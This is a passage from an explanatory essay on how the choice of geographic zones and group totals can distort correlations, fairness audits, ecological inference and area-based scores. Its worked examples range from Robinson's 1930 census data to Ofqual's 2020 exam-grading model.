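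Statisticians describe such patterns by splitting a map into waves of different lengths, much as sound can be split into frequencies. The coherence at each wavelength measures how closely the two variables move together at that scale. Huang proves that the zonal correlation is a weighted average of the coherences, multiplied by a factor of at most 1. It can therefore fall outside the range of the coherences only by being closer to zero than all of them. Large zones give most of the weight to long waves.

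These limits can still be wide. Huang simulated two variables that shared a broad pattern but had opposite patterns at medium distances. The correlation was −0.40 for single pixels, changed sign between blocks 8 and 16 pixels wide, and reached 0.91 for blocks of 256 by 256 pixels. All of these values fell within the limits of −0.98 and 0.91. An agency using the larger blocks would have concluded that places high in one variable tended to be high in the other, when the opposite was true for single pixels.

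The correlation between two variables stays the same for every size and shape of zone only if both variables have the same share of their variation at each wavelength and their coherence is the same at every wavelength. Agreement between tract and county results does not prove this, because a third map could still give a different correlation.

Regression slopes shift too. A group average gives an unbiased slope if its errors are pure Berkson errors. If the analyst also averages the outcome, the slope stays unbiased only if the explanatory variable in each place is unrelated to the unexplained part of the outcome both there and in neighbouring places. When Huang violated only the condition about neighbours, the estimated slope rose from its true value of 1 to 1.34 as the blocks grew to 64 pixels wide.

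The limits for independently drawn zones assume that the variables have the same statistical behavior across the whole region. They apply to the average result over many maps that the same process could have produced, and the result for one real map will differ from that average by an amount Huang does not bound.

### City rankings

Governments often use area statistics to rank places, and the order can depend on the zones used. In *Spatial Dimensions of Algorithmic Transparency*, Gupta, Long and colleagues (2021) checked a ranking of American metropolitan areas by economic segregation that the urban researchers Richard Florida and Charlotta Mellander had calculated from census tracts. Tallahassee, Florida, ranked as the most segregated overall. On one component, the segregation of wealthy households, Gupta and colleagues ranked Tallahassee 14th using tracts but 92nd using block groups, the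 smaller units inside tracts. Nashville fell from 21st to 145th.

Gupta and colleagues prove that their index, which measures how unevenly two groups are spread, cannot fall when each zone is split into smaller ones. But it rises by different amounts in different cities, so their ranking changes. Some of the change may be sampling error, because survey estimates for small areas are based on few households. In Tallahassee, the published ranking led residents to question a 30-year programme of redevelopment in poor neighbourhoods and to ask whether its tax revenue should go to creating jobs instead. City leaders disputed the result and asked for a better measure.

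Even with smaller zones, the result depends on where the boundaries are drawn. *Measuring Diversity and Segregation with Convex Functions* (Chodrow, 2026) compares two invented cities of nine blocks, where each block has residents from only one group. In one city, blocks of the same group are scattered like the squares of a checkerboard, and in the other they are grouped together. An index based only on who lives in each block gives both cities the same score. Merging neighbouring blocks would make the checkerboard city look much more mixed, but would change the clustered city's score less.

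### Fairness audits by area

An auditor can check whether a model treats some places worse than others by comparing its decisions inside and outside each zone. For example, suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants across a city but only 40% of the 100 applicants in one neighbourhood. In a group of that size, a gap of 20 percentage points or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. On a coarser map, the neighbourhood might share a zone with 300 other applicants, 60% of whom were approved. The zone's approval rate would then be 55%, only 5 points below the city's. If the city had 200 zones of that size and the lender treated them all alike, about eight would show a gap at least that large by chance. The auditor would have no good reason to investigate this zone, even though the neighbourhood's approval rate is still 40%.

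Someone who chooses the map after seeing the decisions can hide a disparity almost completely. Huang proves that a finely divisible population can always be mapped so that every zone has the same average, and that connected zones can come as close to this as the mapmaker likes. The relief programme's third map does this with eight households. A lender that picked the zones for its own audit could pass a test that it would fail on another map. An auditor who tried maps until one zone looked bad could wrongly report a disparity, unless the statistical test allowed for the number of maps tried.

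Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, extend such audits to all the places where people regularly spend time. In their example, a group's members visit the same place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block each week. A lender approves 40% of them and 60% of everyone else, without using religion or income directly. An audit by home address could miss this gap because the group's members may live in many areas.

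The zones matter even more here than in an audit by address, because a new map can change which zones contain a person's home, workplace and shops, and so which group the person belongs to. Lettich and colleagues therefore repeat the audit on several grids with different cell sizes and alignments. They tested the method on thousands of artificial datasets with planted unfair treatment. The method was effective at detecting the unfairness and identifying the people affected, but its precision in locating the places involved depended on the grid's resolution.

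Earlier audit methods also used several maps. Lettich and colleagues consider one of these methods still vulnerable to someone who merges badly treated areas with fairly treated neighbours, although its developers described it as resistant to the modifiable areal unit problem. Using many maps makes it less likely that a disparity will be hidden by accident, but it offers less protection if the organisation under audit supplies the maps.

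### Boundaries fixed by law

Agencies often reply that their districts are not arbitrary, because the law fixes them and analysts cannot move them. This is a good answer to the charge of manipulation. Huang treats fixed administrative areas as drawn without regard to the data, so the theorem that allows any correlation does not apply to them. A legal boundary is also public and the same for everyone, which makes decisions easier to predict and challenge. If the law gives money to the districts themselves, there is no mismatch.

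The reply is weaker when the decision is about a household. Officials often draw areas for administrative convenience, and ReStore's *Further Readings* describes such boundaries as "imposed", with no meaningful relation to the variables of interest. The law explains why a household is in district B, but it does not make B's average income a good estimate of the household's.

The law also usually provides more than one set of boundaries. An American home lies in a block group, a tract, a county, a congressional district and a ZIP code, and somebody has to choose which of them enters the database. In Flint, the state's analysts used ZIP codes, although the city limits were just as official and matched the water system much better. Some legal boundaries are also not independent of the data. The parties that proposed Iowa's congressional districts had an interest in how the counties voted, which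 was one of the two variables that Openshaw and Taylor correlated.

Finally, Wong points out that administrative areas, political districts and census units can all be redrawn. If a government moved the line between districts A and B as in the second map, the household on 700 would start to receive the payment and the household on 1,500 would lose it on the day the new boundary took effect, even though neither income had changed.

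## What group totals reveal about the people in the group

Someone who chooses the boundaries can produce almost any correlation between district averages. Most analysts have to use the published districts, and want to use the totals to learn about the people in them. The ecological fallacy is assuming that a relation found among groups also holds among the individuals in them. Ecological inference means estimating relations among individuals from group totals or averages, under stated assumptions. Election analysts rely on it because ballots are secret, and epidemiologists because they often have only totals.

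### Birthplace and illiteracy in 1930

The best-known warning is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used the 1930 US census to correlate foreign birth with illiteracy, first among individuals and then among groups. Among people aged ten or over, 9.9% of those born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States, so the correlation was positive, at 0.118. But across states, the percentage of residents born abroad and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of −0.526, and across the nine census divisions it was −0.619. An analyst with only the state figures would probably have concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. The sign changed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

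In his other example, the group correlations had the right sign but were too large. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 among states and 0.946 among the nine divisions.

In 2011 the sociologist Manfred te Grotenhuis and two colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and that his correlation of −0.53 between foreign birth and illiteracy should have been −0.46. In *Expeditie Robinson*, an essay in a Dutch statistics magazine, Starmans (2018) calls the errors small and considers the warning still justified.

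Robinson explained that group totals do not determine how many people in the group have both of two traits. In 1930 New England had 76,000 Black residents and 244,000 illiterate residents aged ten or over. Those totals are compatible with any number of illiterate Black residents from none to 76,000. The census counted 4,000. If the totals stayed the same, changing that number would change the correlation among individuals but not the correlation among census divisions. Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot stand in for individual ones.

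### Two explanations for the same totals

Suppose an agency's fraud software flags residents in three districts of 1,000 people each. An auditor wants to know whether it flags members of group A more often than members of group B, but the agency publishes only district totals. Group A makes up 20%, 50% and 80% of the three districts, and the software flags 10%, 25% and 40% of all residents in them, respectively. The last two columns show two ways this could have happened.

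| District | Members of A | Members of B | Residents flagged | Flagged in A and B if only the group matters | Flagged in A and B if only the district matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 100 | 100 and 0 | 20 and 80 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 250 | 250 and 0 | 125 and 125 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 400 | 400 and 0 | 320 and 80 |
| All | 1,500 | 1,500 | 750 | 750 and 0 | 465 and 285 |
| Rate | | | 25% | 50% and 0% | 31% and 19% |

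The same published totals could come from two different rules. The software might decide only by group, flagging half of A and nobody in B, wherever they live. Or it might decide only by district, treating A and B alike within each one, in which case A's overall rate is higher only because most of its members live where the software flags more people.

The statistician Leo Goodman set out the regression that gives the first answer in 1953. Let *x* be A's share of a district, *y* the share of residents flagged, and *a* and *b* the rates for A and B in that district. Then the following is always true:

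$$y = x\,a + (1-x)\,b$$

Goodman's regression treats *a* and *b* as the same in every district. The analyst fits a straight line through the districts and extends it to a hypothetical district with no members of A, where *y* equals *b*, and to one with only members of A, where *y* equals *a*. In the example the line is *y* = 0.5*x*, so *b* is 0% and *a* is 50%.

The slope of that line mixes two things. One is the gap between A and B within the same district. The other is any tendency for everybody's rate to be higher where A's share is higher. Suppose that B's rate in a district is *kx* and A's rate is *g* higher. Putting these into the identity gives:

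$$y = x\,(g + kx) + (1-x)\,kx = (g + k)\,x$$

The regression finds only the sum of *g* and *k*, here 0.5. The group alone could account for this (*g* = 0.5, *k* = 0), as could the district alone (*g* = 0, *k* = 0.5). Mixtures of the two fit just as well, including some in which *g* is negative, meaning that the software flags A less often than B in every district. Adding districts does not by itself separate *g* from *k*, because each one adds one equation and two unknown rates, as Cho and Manski (2008) point out in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*.

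The neighbourhood model assumes that only the district matters, so it gives both groups the district's rate. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that its estimate of the gap between the groups always equals Goodman's estimate multiplied by the share of the variation in group membership that lies between districts. In the example, that share is 24% and Goodman's estimate is 50 points, so the neighbourhood model's estimate is 12 points, the gap between 31% and 19%. When each group is spread fairly evenly over the districts, the share is small and the two estimates differ widely.

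The American presidential election of 1968 shows how misleading the slope can be. George Wallace ran on a segregationist platform and won over a third of the vote in the former Confederate states. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) plots his share of the vote in each county against the Black share of the population. In South Carolina the line slopes down, as one would expect. In North Carolina it slopes up, so Goodman's regression would suggest that Black voters there preferred Wallace. In a survey from the time, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted in the former Confederate states said they voted for him. White voters in North Carolina supported him more strongly in counties with more Black residents, so in the notation above, a large positive *k* outweighs a negative *g*.

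Cho and Manski quote Goodman's view that the regression could support conclusions about individuals only "in very special circumstances", namely when members of a group behave alike wherever they live.

### Limits that need no assumptions

In the same year as Goodman's article, the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed that totals still rule some answers out. Their bounds follow from counting. The software cannot flag more members of A than there are flagged residents, or more than there are members of A. Equally, if it flags more people than B has members, the remainder must belong to A. As shares of A, these limits are:

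$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{y-(1-x)}{x}\right)\ \le\ a\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{y}{x}\right)$$

Swapping *x* and 1 − *x* gives the bounds for B. In district 2, the 250 flagged residents could all belong to A or all belong to B, so A's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. In district 3, the software flags 400 people and B has only 200 members, so at least 200 of the 400 belong to A.

| District | A's rate | B's rate |
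|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 50% | 0% to 12.5% |
| 2 | 0% to 50% | 0% to 50% |
| 3 | 25% to 50% | 0% to 100% |
| All | 13% to 50% | 0% to 37% |

Goodman's answer, that the software flags 50% of A and 0% of B, is at one end of the possible range. At the other end, the software flags 13% of A and 37% of B. The auditor can therefore rule out rates above 50% for A, but cannot tell from the totals which group the software flags more often.

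Bounds are tight for a group that makes up nearly all of a district. Cho and Manski reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of employed women in Chicago in 1940. There were 33,674 women in domestic service and 27,601 nonwhite women in any job, so at least 6,073 domestic workers must have been white. White women were 93% of all employed women, so between 1.6% and 8.8% of them were domestic workers. For nonwhite women, the totals allowed any rate from 0% to 100%.

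The bounds for both groups are tight when most members of each group live in districts made up almost entirely of that group. Suppose the agency published its totals by street block. If half the blocks were 95% A with a flag rate of 30%, and the other half were 5% A with a flag rate of 20%, A's overall rate would lie between 25% and 35%, and B's between 15% and 25%. The auditor could then conclude, without assuming anything about how the software behaves, that it flags A at least as often as B.

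Huang has generalised the bounds to any two variables that take values between 0 and 1, and proves that no narrower range is justified without extra assumptions if the population is finely divisible. The range of possible covariances between the individual values has this width:

$$\text{width} = \sum_j p_j\,\min(x_j,\; y_j,\; 1-x_j,\; 1-y_j)$$

Here *p* is each district's share of the population. A district adds nothing if either of its two averages is 0 or 1, and it adds most if both are one half. The three districts contribute 0.10, 0.25 and 0.20, which average 0.183. Dividing 0.183 by the variance of group membership, 0.25, gives a 73-point range for the gap between A's rate and B's. The street blocks give a 20-point range.

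Across individuals in the three districts, the correlation between group and flag could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.58, although the correlation among district averages is exactly 1. Huang suggests using the width of this range as an index of how far the ecological fallacy could mislead. Anyone with the totals can calculate it before choosing an estimator. When the range is wide, any single estimate will come mostly from the estimator's assumptions.

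### King's method

In 1997 the political scientist Gary King published the book *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*. His method combines the bounds with Goodman's regression, as he confirms in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference*, a reply to reviews by three geographers. For each district, the identity limits the two groups' rates to pairs that lie on a line. In district 2, for example, the two rates must add up to 50%, so if A's is 30%, B's is 20%.

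King then assumes that the pairs of rates for all the districts come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off so that no rate is below 0% or above 100%. The method fits this distribution to the lines and uses it to estimate where each district lies on its line. Districts with tight bounds therefore help to estimate the rates in districts with wide bounds.

One advantage of King's method is that it always gives possible rates. Had the software flagged 8%, 25% and 42% of residents, Goodman's regression would have put B's rate at −3%. But King's method is no better than the regression at separating *g* from *k*. The lines for the three districts all pass through the point where A's rate is 50% and B's is 0%, so the fitted distribution would concentrate there and King's basic method would give roughly Goodman's answer. If only the district mattered, that answer would be wrong by 19 points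 for each group. Elzayn and colleagues note that King's model, like Goodman's, starts by assuming that a group's rate is unrelated to the district's make-up, although the bounds can pull the estimates away from that assumption.

A 1998 review by the statistician David Freedman and three colleagues led to an exchange with King in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. McCue, who examined the method's foundations, says the review essentially showed that one could find datasets on which the procedure failed, and calls this a time-honoured tradition in the field. Such examples refute the claim to have solved the problem in general, but they are less useful for choosing a method. When totals leave wide bounds, very different truths are compatible with them, so a critic can find a case that defeats any point estimate. It matters more whether a method's assumption is plausible for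 the data at hand.

### What an estimate has to assume

Kuriwaki and McCartan count more than twenty sets of authors who have proposed methods or adjustments since King's book. They argue that the methods they review, which all produce a single estimate, require a district's make-up and population to be unrelated, on average, to the rates of the groups living in it. If that holds, Goodman's regression gives the right answer in large samples even if the rates vary between districts for other reasons, so Goodman's stricter condition that rates never vary is not necessary.

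Without further information, it is rarely believable that districts' make-up is unrelated to the rates within their groups, as the requirement demands. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2026) gives the example of air pollution, where the requirement would mean that low-income residents of Los Angeles and of rural Montana breathe equally polluted air on average. The remedy is to hold other characteristics of the districts fixed, so that the requirement applies only among districts that are otherwise alike.

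In the fraud example, the obvious characteristic is how often inspectors visit. Suppose the auditor finds two more districts that inspectors visit exactly as often as district 2, one with 20% of its residents in A and the other with 80%. If the software flags 25% of residents in both, group membership makes no difference to the flag rate in districts of this kind. If it flags 10% in the first and 40% in the second, it flags 50% of A and none of B. Both conclusions depend on visits being the only relevant difference between the districts.

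The comparison also needs similar districts that differ in make-up, a condition statisticians call positivity. If inspectors always visit districts with more members of A more often, no two districts will have equal visits and different make-ups, and no estimator can separate the effects of visits and make-up without extrapolating.

Under the requirement, the average flag rate has a simple form:

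$$E[y \mid x, z] = x\,a(z) + (1-x)\,b(z)$$

Here *z* stands for the characteristics held fixed. The functions *a*(*z*) and *b*(*z*) can have any shape, but the flag rate is a straight line in *x* when *z* is fixed. An analyst can therefore run an ordinary regression in which each group's share is multiplied by the district characteristics. McCartan and Kuriwaki's semiparametric estimator, first released in 2025, uses machine learning to estimate *a*(*z*) and *b*(*z*) so that it can handle many characteristics at once. It adds a correction designed to keep errors in the learned functions from biasing the result.

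The straight line also provides a test, because a curve would be evidence against the requirement. Its developers acknowledge that the test has limited power. The points for the three districts, for example, lie exactly on a line, yet the requirement is false if only the district matters. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues, against most of the literature, that regression with suitable corrections can provide valid tests of the neighbourhood model. In the example, the two explanations produce the same totals, so a test must add some restriction on how rates vary to decide between them. McCartan and Kuriwaki recommend relying mainly on a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much an estimate would change if the analyst had left out an important characteristic.

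Kuriwaki and McCartan tested established and new methods on election data for which the true answers were known. Every method tended to exaggerate differences in party preference between racial groups, partly because Black voters in heavily Black neighbourhoods had a disproportionate influence on the estimate for all Black voters. Every method also tended to underestimate how many people split their ticket, voting for different parties for different offices, because these voters were scarcest in the areas with the most influence on the regression line. Both errors arose because extreme districts largely determine the line, and the people who live in them can differ from other members of their group.

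Another bias can arise when the two averages for each district come from different surveys. Li (2025), in *Assessing and adjusting for bias in ecological analysis using multiple sample datasets*, simulated 200 groups with a true slope of 1.00. When each survey covered 75% of the people, the slope between the group averages was 0.73. In Li's formula, the slope shrinks in proportion to the share of people surveyed. The formula assumes that each group is a collection of independent individuals, so group averages differ only by chance.

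Real districts usually differ by more than that. If the auditor had estimated A's share in the three districts from 100 people in each, the slope would have shrunk by only about 3%. With the same sample sizes but true shares of 48%, 50% and 52%, it would have shrunk by about 90%, because most of the apparent differences between districts would have been sampling error.

### Assuming a direction instead of a size

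Elzayn and colleagues propose a method that falls between wide bounds and doubtful point estimates. It requires assuming the direction, but not the size, of the two associations that the slope combines. If members of both groups have higher flag rates in districts where A's share is higher, Goodman's regression exaggerates the gap, so the gap in the example is at most 50 points. If the software flags A more often than B within districts, the neighbourhood model understates the gap, so it is at least 12 points.

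The auditor needs to know only that the two associations have the same sign, not which sign it is. They cannot both be negative, because the gap would then have to be both below 12 points and above 50. Assuming that they have the same sign, which the researchers call contextual reinforcement, therefore puts A's rate between 31% and 50% and B's between 0% and 19%. Under the plain bounds alone, either rate could be higher.

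The researchers applied the method to Covid-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans, using county totals. They expected reinforcement on theoretical grounds, because if Republicans are more hesitant, counties with many Republicans are also more likely to have policies and social norms that discourage vaccination. They also linked about one million people's health records to voter registrations. In this sample, Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats within counties, and the association across counties had the same sign. The method gave vaccination rates of 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The range for the gap was about 67% narrower than with the plain bounds, and it excluded zero.

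The sample was not representative, but it was large, and the method needed only the signs of the effects from it. The result is therefore more credible than one that depended on their size. A wrong sign does more damage than a wrong size. In North Carolina in 1968, white voters' support for Wallace rose with the Black share of a county, while Black voters supported him less than white voters did. An analyst who assumed that these two associations reinforced each other would have wrongly concluded that Black voters were more likely to support him.

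### Whether to infer anything at all

Some researchers refuse to draw conclusions about individuals from group data. In *Bats, bugs, and babies*, Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025) criticise a study of American counties where a disease had killed bats. The study concluded that farmers used 31.1% more insecticide to make up for the loss of the insect-eating bats, and that infant mortality rose by 7.9% as a result. One of the critics' objections is that a baby's survival depends on individual factors, such as the parents' circumstances and health care, which county averages cannot capture. They illustrate the problem with 16 invented people in four groups, for whom the correlation between two variables is 0.998 across the group averages but −0.072 across the individuals.

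The critics' objection is strong against the claim that insecticide harmed particular babies. It is weaker against the claim that mortality rose in the affected counties, because that claim is only about counties. The critics dispute that claim on other grounds, such as the uncertainty of the estimates.

Defenders of ecological inference reply that individual data often do not exist. Ballots are secret, for example, so American courts hear estimates of how racial groups voted when they decide Voting Rights Act cases. The alternative is usually a survey, but Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that samples and self-reported votes may be unrepresentative. They also criticise their own side, because many people use ecological inference without asking whether the ecological fallacy applies.

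Robinson assumed that researchers who correlate areas really want to know about individuals. Starmans finds this odd in a sociology journal, because sociologists also study groups for their own sake. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* also questions the belief that associations among individuals are intrinsically truer than those among groups. If a ministry wants to know whether districts with more inspectors have less fraud, comparing districts answers the question, provided nothing else explains the difference.

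A complete refusal to draw conclusions from group totals also ignores what can be proved from them. Robinson's New England figures aren't useful for estimating Black illiteracy, but they narrow the white rate to between 2.5% and 3.7%. Even if all 76,000 Black residents had been illiterate, 168,000 of the 244,000 illiterate residents would have been white. The census put the white rate at 3.6%.

Where bounds are wide, the disagreement is about whether outside knowledge is good enough to narrow them. Cho and Manski describe a continuum from ranges that need no assumptions to precise figures that need strong ones, and advise judging each application by the consequences of an error. For Wallace's voters and for vaccination, the convincing evidence came from individual records or interviews, even though these covered only some people. An auditor with a limited budget may therefore learn more from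 checking a few hundred people in the three districts than from collecting totals for many more districts.

### Rates for groups and values for people

Knowing a group's exact rate rarely reveals any one member's value. Suppose the auditor knows that the software flags 31% of A and 19% of B, and has to guess whether a particular resident was flagged. Because both rates are below 50%, the best guess for everybody is "not flagged", which is wrong for 25% of residents. The best guess and its error rate would be the same without the group rates. If the true rates were 50% and 0%, any guess about a member of A would have an even chance of being right, and the error rate across all residents would still be 25%.

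A rate of exactly 0% or 100% is the exception, because it applies to every member of the group. But it should come from a count, not an assumption. If the auditor accepted Goodman's estimate of 0% for B when only the district mattered, they would conclude that the software had flagged no one in B, when it had flagged 285 of its members.

After the 2004 election for governor of Washington State, a court had to decide whether a precinct's results could show how particular people had voted. The losing side had identified people who voted illegally. Because their ballots were secret, the losing side proposed to assume that they had split between the candidates in the same proportions as their precincts, and to adjust the result. An expert witness compared this to working out one baseball player's batting average from his team's. The illegal voters were not a representative sample of their precincts,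 and the judge rejected the argument as an ecological fallacy.

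## Judging a person by the figures of their area or school

The judge in Washington refused to infer how a person had voted from the results in their precinct. Hospitals, insurers and exam boards regularly make this kind of inference. Whether the inference is wrong depends on what they are trying to learn about the person from the group figure.

### Causes and stand-ins

A figure for an area can describe something that affects the people who live there, such as polluted air or a shortage of clinics, or it can stand in for a value that each of them has, such as income. If a town has one clinic for 50,000 people, software can safely put that figure in every resident's record, because it describes surroundings they share. Using the town's average income as each resident's own income is a mismatch. A figure for surroundings is also a mismatch if conditions vary within the area, so a town's average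 air pollution is wrong for a house beside the motorway.

Ross-Driscoll, McElroy and Adler (2023), in *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation*, make a related distinction between derived measures, which summarise an area's residents, and integral measures, which describe the place itself, such as its green space or health services. They criticise medical researchers for treating the two as interchangeable. The distinction is a useful first check, but derived measures can also be causes. A high poverty rate may mean worse shops and services for everyone in the neighbourhood, including richer residents.

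One variable can therefore do both jobs at once. Suppose that a household's risk of some disease, in percent, is 60 minus 0.02 for each unit of its own income and minus 0.01 for each unit of its district's average income. Like Goodman's regression, a model that has only the district average finds the sum of the two effects, here a slope of −0.03. Here are its estimates for two households from the relief programme:

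| Household | Own income | District average | True risk | Estimate from the district average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In district A | 1,500 | 900 | 21% | 33% |
| In district B | 700 | 1,100 | 35% | 27% |

The estimates match the average risk in each district exactly, but they rank these two households in the wrong order. If risk depended only on the district and not on the household's own income, the same estimates would be right for every household.

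### What a learned model does with an area figure

The relief programme's rule treats the district average as if it were the household's income. A model trained on past cases instead estimates how often people in areas with that average had the outcome, and predicts that rate for the next person from such an area. The prediction can be correct for the area as a whole, and the model can rank areas well.

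A model that uses area figures cannot distinguish two neighbours whose other inputs are the same, because identical inputs produce identical outputs. More training cases make the estimate of the area's rate more precise but do not help distinguish the neighbours. Adding age or occupation would separate neighbours who differ in those respects, but the model still could not detect any remaining differences in income.

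The area under the curve (AUC) is a common measure of how well a model separates people who have an outcome from those who don't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in one district need help, and 30 of the 100 in another. A model that scores each person only by their district's exact rate has an AUC of 0.57.

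### Social needs at American health centres

American community health centres, which mainly serve people on low incomes, ask some of their patients about "social risks" such as hunger, unstable housing or lack of transport. Asking takes time, while indices of neighbourhood deprivation are free. *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* (Bensken, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the indices could identify the patients with social risks. The study used records of 1.33 million adults who visited centres in 22 states in 2021. The centres had screened 244,155 of them, and 25.2% of those reported at least one social risk.

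The researchers gave each patient the score of their census tract on three indices, each combining 5 to 17 census indicators such as income and education. Using 70% of the screened patients, they found the cutoff on each index that best separated patients with social risks from those without. They tested the cutoffs on the other 30%. The AUCs were 0.47, 0.48 and 0.49, which is no better than chance. The cutoffs classified 63% to 68% of patients correctly, whereas predicting that nobody had a social risk would have been right for about 75%.

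The three indices correlate with one another at 0.84 or more, so testing all three adds little to testing one. Bensken and colleagues suggest that tracts may still be too large, that census data are out of date by the time they appear, and that needs change quickly, for instance when somebody loses a job. The AUCs may also have been lower because more than half of the network's patients lived at or below the poverty line, and so probably differed from one another less than the residents of their tracts did. Differences between the centres' questionnaires may have lowered the AUCs too. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, 38% of the variation in positive answers lay between health systems, and no neighbourhood index could predict which questionnaire a clinic used.

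### Eight measures of health and mortality

A larger study, *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* (2025), seems to point the other way. Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues linked the medical records of more than 2.8 million patients to census data and compared eight area measures with each patient's own education, poverty and occupation. People in the most deprived fifth of areas had higher odds of high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney disease and death than people in the least deprived fifth. Individual education and poverty predicted death better than the area measures, but the area measures generally predicted the three diseases better. The researchers conclude that area measures are suitable for purposes such as adjusting payments to doctors.

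The two studies are compatible because they addressed different questions. A neighbourhood's history may be reflected in a disease that develops over decades but not in a shortage of food this month. Many of Limburg and colleagues' patients had private insurance, so their circumstances probably varied more than those of the health centres' patients. Some of the individual data may also have been old, since the census surveys ran from 2005 to 2022 and the diagnoses came from 2019 to 2021.

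The studies also assessed area measures in different ways. Comparing the top and bottom fifths shows whether groups differ, which they can even when the measure predicts little about any one person. Suppose that the rate of high blood pressure rises in even steps from 30% in the least deprived fifth to 40% in the most deprived. The odds of high blood pressure are then 1.56 times as high in the most deprived fifth as in the least, a difference that a health ministry would take seriously. Yet the AUC for identifying patients with high blood pressure by their fifth is only 0.54. Limburg and colleagues found correlations of just 0.11 to 0.33 between area and individual measures. Such a measure can be a basis for paying a clinic with thousands of patients, because the differences between patients largely average out, but not for a decision about one patient.

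The choice of index also affects how deprived an area appears. Rollings, Noppert and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices*, ranked 71,724 census tracts on two of the most widely used indices, the Area Deprivation Index and the Social Vulnerability Index. The rankings correlated at 0.51, and only 44.4% of tracts fell in the same or a neighbouring tenth on both. Of the tracts in the most vulnerable tenth on the Social Vulnerability Index, 19% were among the least deprived 40% on the Area Deprivation Index. These tracts had a median home value of about $426,000, which lowers the deprivation score, but owners occupied only a quarter of the homes. A system using the Area Deprivation Index would treat a poor tenant there as well off because of the value of other people's homes.

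### A risk score for newborn babies

Some scores mix individual and area data. *Development and validation of an epidemiological risk score for neonatal death* (Areco, Bandiera-Paiva and colleagues, 2025) presents a score for predicting which babies will die in their first 28 days, based on 5.7 million births in the Brazilian state of São Paulo. Most points come from the baby's own record, such as 4 for a low birth weight and up to 10 for a severe congenital anomaly. The score adds one point if the mother's municipality has fewer public-sector nurses per person than average, and another if fewer of its residents than average have private health insurance.

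A girl with a low birth weight, born early by caesarean section, has 8 points if she has no other risk factors. The cutoff that best separated the babies who died from those who survived was 9, so a single point for her municipality would bring her to it. The shortage of nurses could plausibly affect her care, but insurance coverage is included as a proxy for social and economic status, and her own mother may be insured.

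The conversion into points also exaggerates the municipal factors. The scale gives every risk factor at least one point, and across the whole scale each extra point corresponds to odds of death about 1.9 times as high. In the underlying model, the odds were only 1.06 times as high where nurses were scarce and 1.18 times as high where insurance was rare.

Areco and colleagues warn that giving everyone in a municipality the same points may lead to the ecological fallacy, and that the points describe a baby's surroundings, not its individual exposure. They wanted more individual data, but more than 10% of the birth records lacked the mother's schooling, so they left schooling out. They recommend the score as a complement to clinical judgement.

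### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of Covid-19. They included A levels, the exams at 18 that decide most university places. A levels are graded from A* to E, with U for a fail. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers for the grade each pupil would probably have got and a ranking of the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how a statistical model then replaced most of the teachers' grades.

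The model began with the school's results in the subject from 2017 to 2019. It adjusted them for prior attainment, meaning how well pupils had done in their GCSEs, the exams at 16. For each grade *k*, the predicted share of pupils who would get that grade or better was:

$$P_k = c_k + r\,(q_k - p_k)$$

Here *c* is the share of the school's earlier pupils who reached the grade, *q* is the share that national results would predict from the 2020 pupils' GCSEs, and *p* is the share they would predict from the earlier pupils' GCSEs. The factor *r* reduces the adjustment if GCSE records are missing. In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's earlier pupils had got an A*. The 2020 group had slightly better GCSEs (*q* was 6.5%, *p* was 5.2% and *r* was 0.89), so the prediction rose to 7.9%. For 35 pupils that is 2.8 A* grades, which the model rounded to three and gave to the three pupils their teachers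 had ranked highest.

Finally, the exam boards placed all pupils on a national scale and set the grade boundaries so that overall results matched a national prediction. This could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide. It took the harmonic mean of the numbers of current and earlier pupils, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If the mean was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, they got a blend of the teachers' grades and the model's, and at 15 or above the teachers' grades had no influence. A class of 10 with 30 earlier pupils has a harmonic mean of 15, so the model alone decided its grades.

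### A school with no past A*

If nobody at a school had got an A* in the subject in three years, *c* was zero, and the 2020 class could get an A* only if its GCSE results were better than those of earlier classes. The rounding rule also required an expected total of at least half an A*. In Ofqual's example subject, 36.1% of students in the top tenth by GCSE results got an A*, compared with 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. Suppose a school's 2020 class matches its predecessors, except that students from the top tenth replace some from the fifth tenth, and no GCSE records are missing.

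| Pupils from the top tenth who replace others | Expected A* grades | A* grades before the national adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 |

An outstanding pupil at such a school could not earn an A* unless the national adjustment happened to lift her over the boundary. Her teachers could rank her first, but the ranking didn't show how far ahead of the next pupil she was. A pupil of the same ability at a school with a better record would have got the grade. The model used her own GCSE results only to shift the prediction for her whole class.

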